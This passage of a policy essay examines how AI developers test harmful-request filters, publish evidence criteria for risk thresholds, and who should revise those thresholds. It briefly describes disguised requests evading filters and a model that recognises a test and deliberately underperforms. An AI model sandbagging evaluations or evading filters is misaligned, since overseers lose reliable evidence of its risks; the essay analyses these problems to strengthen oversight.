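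With between 4 and 17 misses, the developer still wouldn't know whether the filter is reliable enough. It should then keep the second check until an improved filter passes a fresh test, because the developer is asking others to rely on the filter. It should also publish the number of attempts, since a pass on the tenth try is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble the requests the filter will face in use. Suppose 95 per cent of harmful requests are crude and the filter misses 1 in 10,000 of them, while the other 5 per cent are skilfully disguised and it misses 1 in 10. (The second rate is plausible, since Astra itself failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of disguised hacking requests in OpenAI's tests.) The true miss rate is then about 1 in 200, five times what the developer assumed. Testers who send only crude requests will probably see no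 misses and declare the assumption supported, even though a representative sample would contradict it 99 per cent of the time.

The tests must also be independent. If the testers produce 3,000 requests by rewording 100 jailbreaks, and the rewordings make no difference to the filter, they have in effect run 100 tests. With no misses in 100 tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 34.

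A filter can also pass every test while some traffic never reaches it, as happened with Anthropic's contractors. If 1 per cent of harmful requests bypass a filter that misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about 1 in 91 harmful requests gets through. The register therefore needs a second entry, in which the developer compares the number of exchanges its models handled each day with the number the filter screened.

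A filter's miss rate per request also differs from its chance of stopping a determined person. Someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past a filter that misses 1 in 1,000. A framework meant to stop persistent attackers therefore also depends on the developer noticing and banning them quickly enough, and that assumption needs its own signpost.

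### Objections to naming the evidence in advance

Anthropic objects that the science is too young for the company to give "highly specific advance detail" about tests and safeguards. It adds in version 3.4 that specific lists of controls for future models have proved "overly rigid".

That is a good reason not to prescribe safeguards for models that nobody has built, but a register only has to cover what the developer believes now. When Anthropic judges that a model is below a threshold, it relies on some belief about what its evidence means, and it can write down that belief along with a result that would count against it. If it can't think of such a result, it should leave the space blank, so that readers can see which assumptions it doesn't know how to check. A final entry can require a review of the whole register whenever a serious incident occurs without warning from any signpost.

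A second worry is that a company will game its published criteria. Its staff may improve its score on a test without improving safety, for example by training a filter on requests much like those in the test. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing the pass mark and letting outsiders write the test and keep it secret. Staff may also choose signposts that will never occur. Reviewers can reduce that risk by proposing entries of their own and publishing any that the developer rejects. Neither remedy would stop a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. If there is evidence of this, the developer should suspend every entry that relies on that test and treat those assumptions as unsupported until it has a better test. Unpublished criteria are still easier to game, because a company can change them without anyone noticing.

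Fixed rules also go out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling, leaving it less sure of its "low" rating. A signpost tied to those tests would have stopped being informative just when it was needed. Each data source should have an expiry condition. For example, the developer might have 60 days to replace a test once any model scores above 90 per cent. The developer could also depart from an entry that had become absurd, if it met the standard for loosening and published its reasons. Some rules would still produce silly results for a few weeks, but that is worth accepting if the alternative is that the company can rewrite any rule it finds inconvenient.

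Publishing the details could help attackers, for example by showing a terrorist which disguised requests a filter misses or a thief which network logs nobody checks. The developer can withhold the test requests and still publish the claim, the pass mark and the result. If even those are sensitive, it can give the full entry to reviewers and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Anyone who later sees the entry can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer hasn't changed the text, including its criteria, since publishing the hash. The developer should add some random characters to the entry before computing the hash, so that nobody can work out a short entry by guessing.

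One objection is that discretion has sometimes produced more caution than any rule required, as with OpenAI's pause in August 2026. In another case, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. A company that expected critics to hold it to every word might be slower to take such voluntary steps.

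A register sets a minimum, though, and leaves the developer free to do more. It could also make voluntary caution more useful. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and says it will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A published entry could state what would satisfy it. How a developer uses its discretion also depends on the pressures it faces. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressures on AI companies, including investors who want new models quickly. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what would lead it to lengthen or shorten the wait.

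### Who should hold the power of revision

All of these proposals leave the developer in charge of its own rules, and some critics think that is the basic mistake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Even a sincere chief executive can find the evidence for a looser rule more persuasive when a strict one would cost billions.

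Anthropic largely agrees, as its preference for third-party governance shows. In version 3.4 of its framework, it also asks countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers can't benefit from the weakest ones. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments act.

Amodei has since become more specific. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his call in June for rigorous testing of frontier models, and for blocking or reversing the release of any that fail. He set out five principles for legislation on 30 November. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, they are:

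- Developers would assess the risk of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
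- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

His reason is that one reckless company can endanger the public, however careful the others are. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The last principle would do most to change who revises thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei would prefer a law under which a qualified agency blocks models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than one that limits the computing power used for research. Anthropic couldn't reword a legal threshold as its models approached it, so such a law would address the conflict of interest far more thoroughly than a two-wordings rule that the company applies to itself.

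Having an agency decide wouldn't ensure that the threshold was right, because an agency can also misjudge a danger. It may also be slower to correct itself, as the Environmental Protection Agency was with air quality. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. The principles, as Stanton and Parekh describe them, don't cover what evidence would lead the agency to move a threshold. The agency would therefore need a register as much as a developer does, with the agency listed as the decision-maker.

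An agency that took over the thresholds would also need expertise that governments may not yet have. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules relies on a stronger government centre for evaluating models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and leaves the prerequisites unstated. The order of steps matters here too, because an agency that took over the thresholds before it could test models well would have to rely on the developers' evidence, and therefore on much of their judgement.

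The law may not come soon either. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

In the meantime, a developer could keep the useful freedom to tighten its framework alone but agree to loosen it only with the consent of an outside body that doesn't profit from the decision. A contract could establish this without legislation. It would be weaker than a law because the developer would choose the body and could decline to renew the contract, and because it would bind only the companies that signed. But Anthropic's collective-action argument has less force against this arrangement, since a careful company wouldn't have to stop while others carried on. It would only have to persuade the outside body before loosening its framework.

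OpenAI's latest proposal lacks such a person. Parekh reports that on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards are proven. This rule for revision makes loosening the limits depend on evidence. But they named no enforcer, so each company would judge for itself when its safeguards had been proven.
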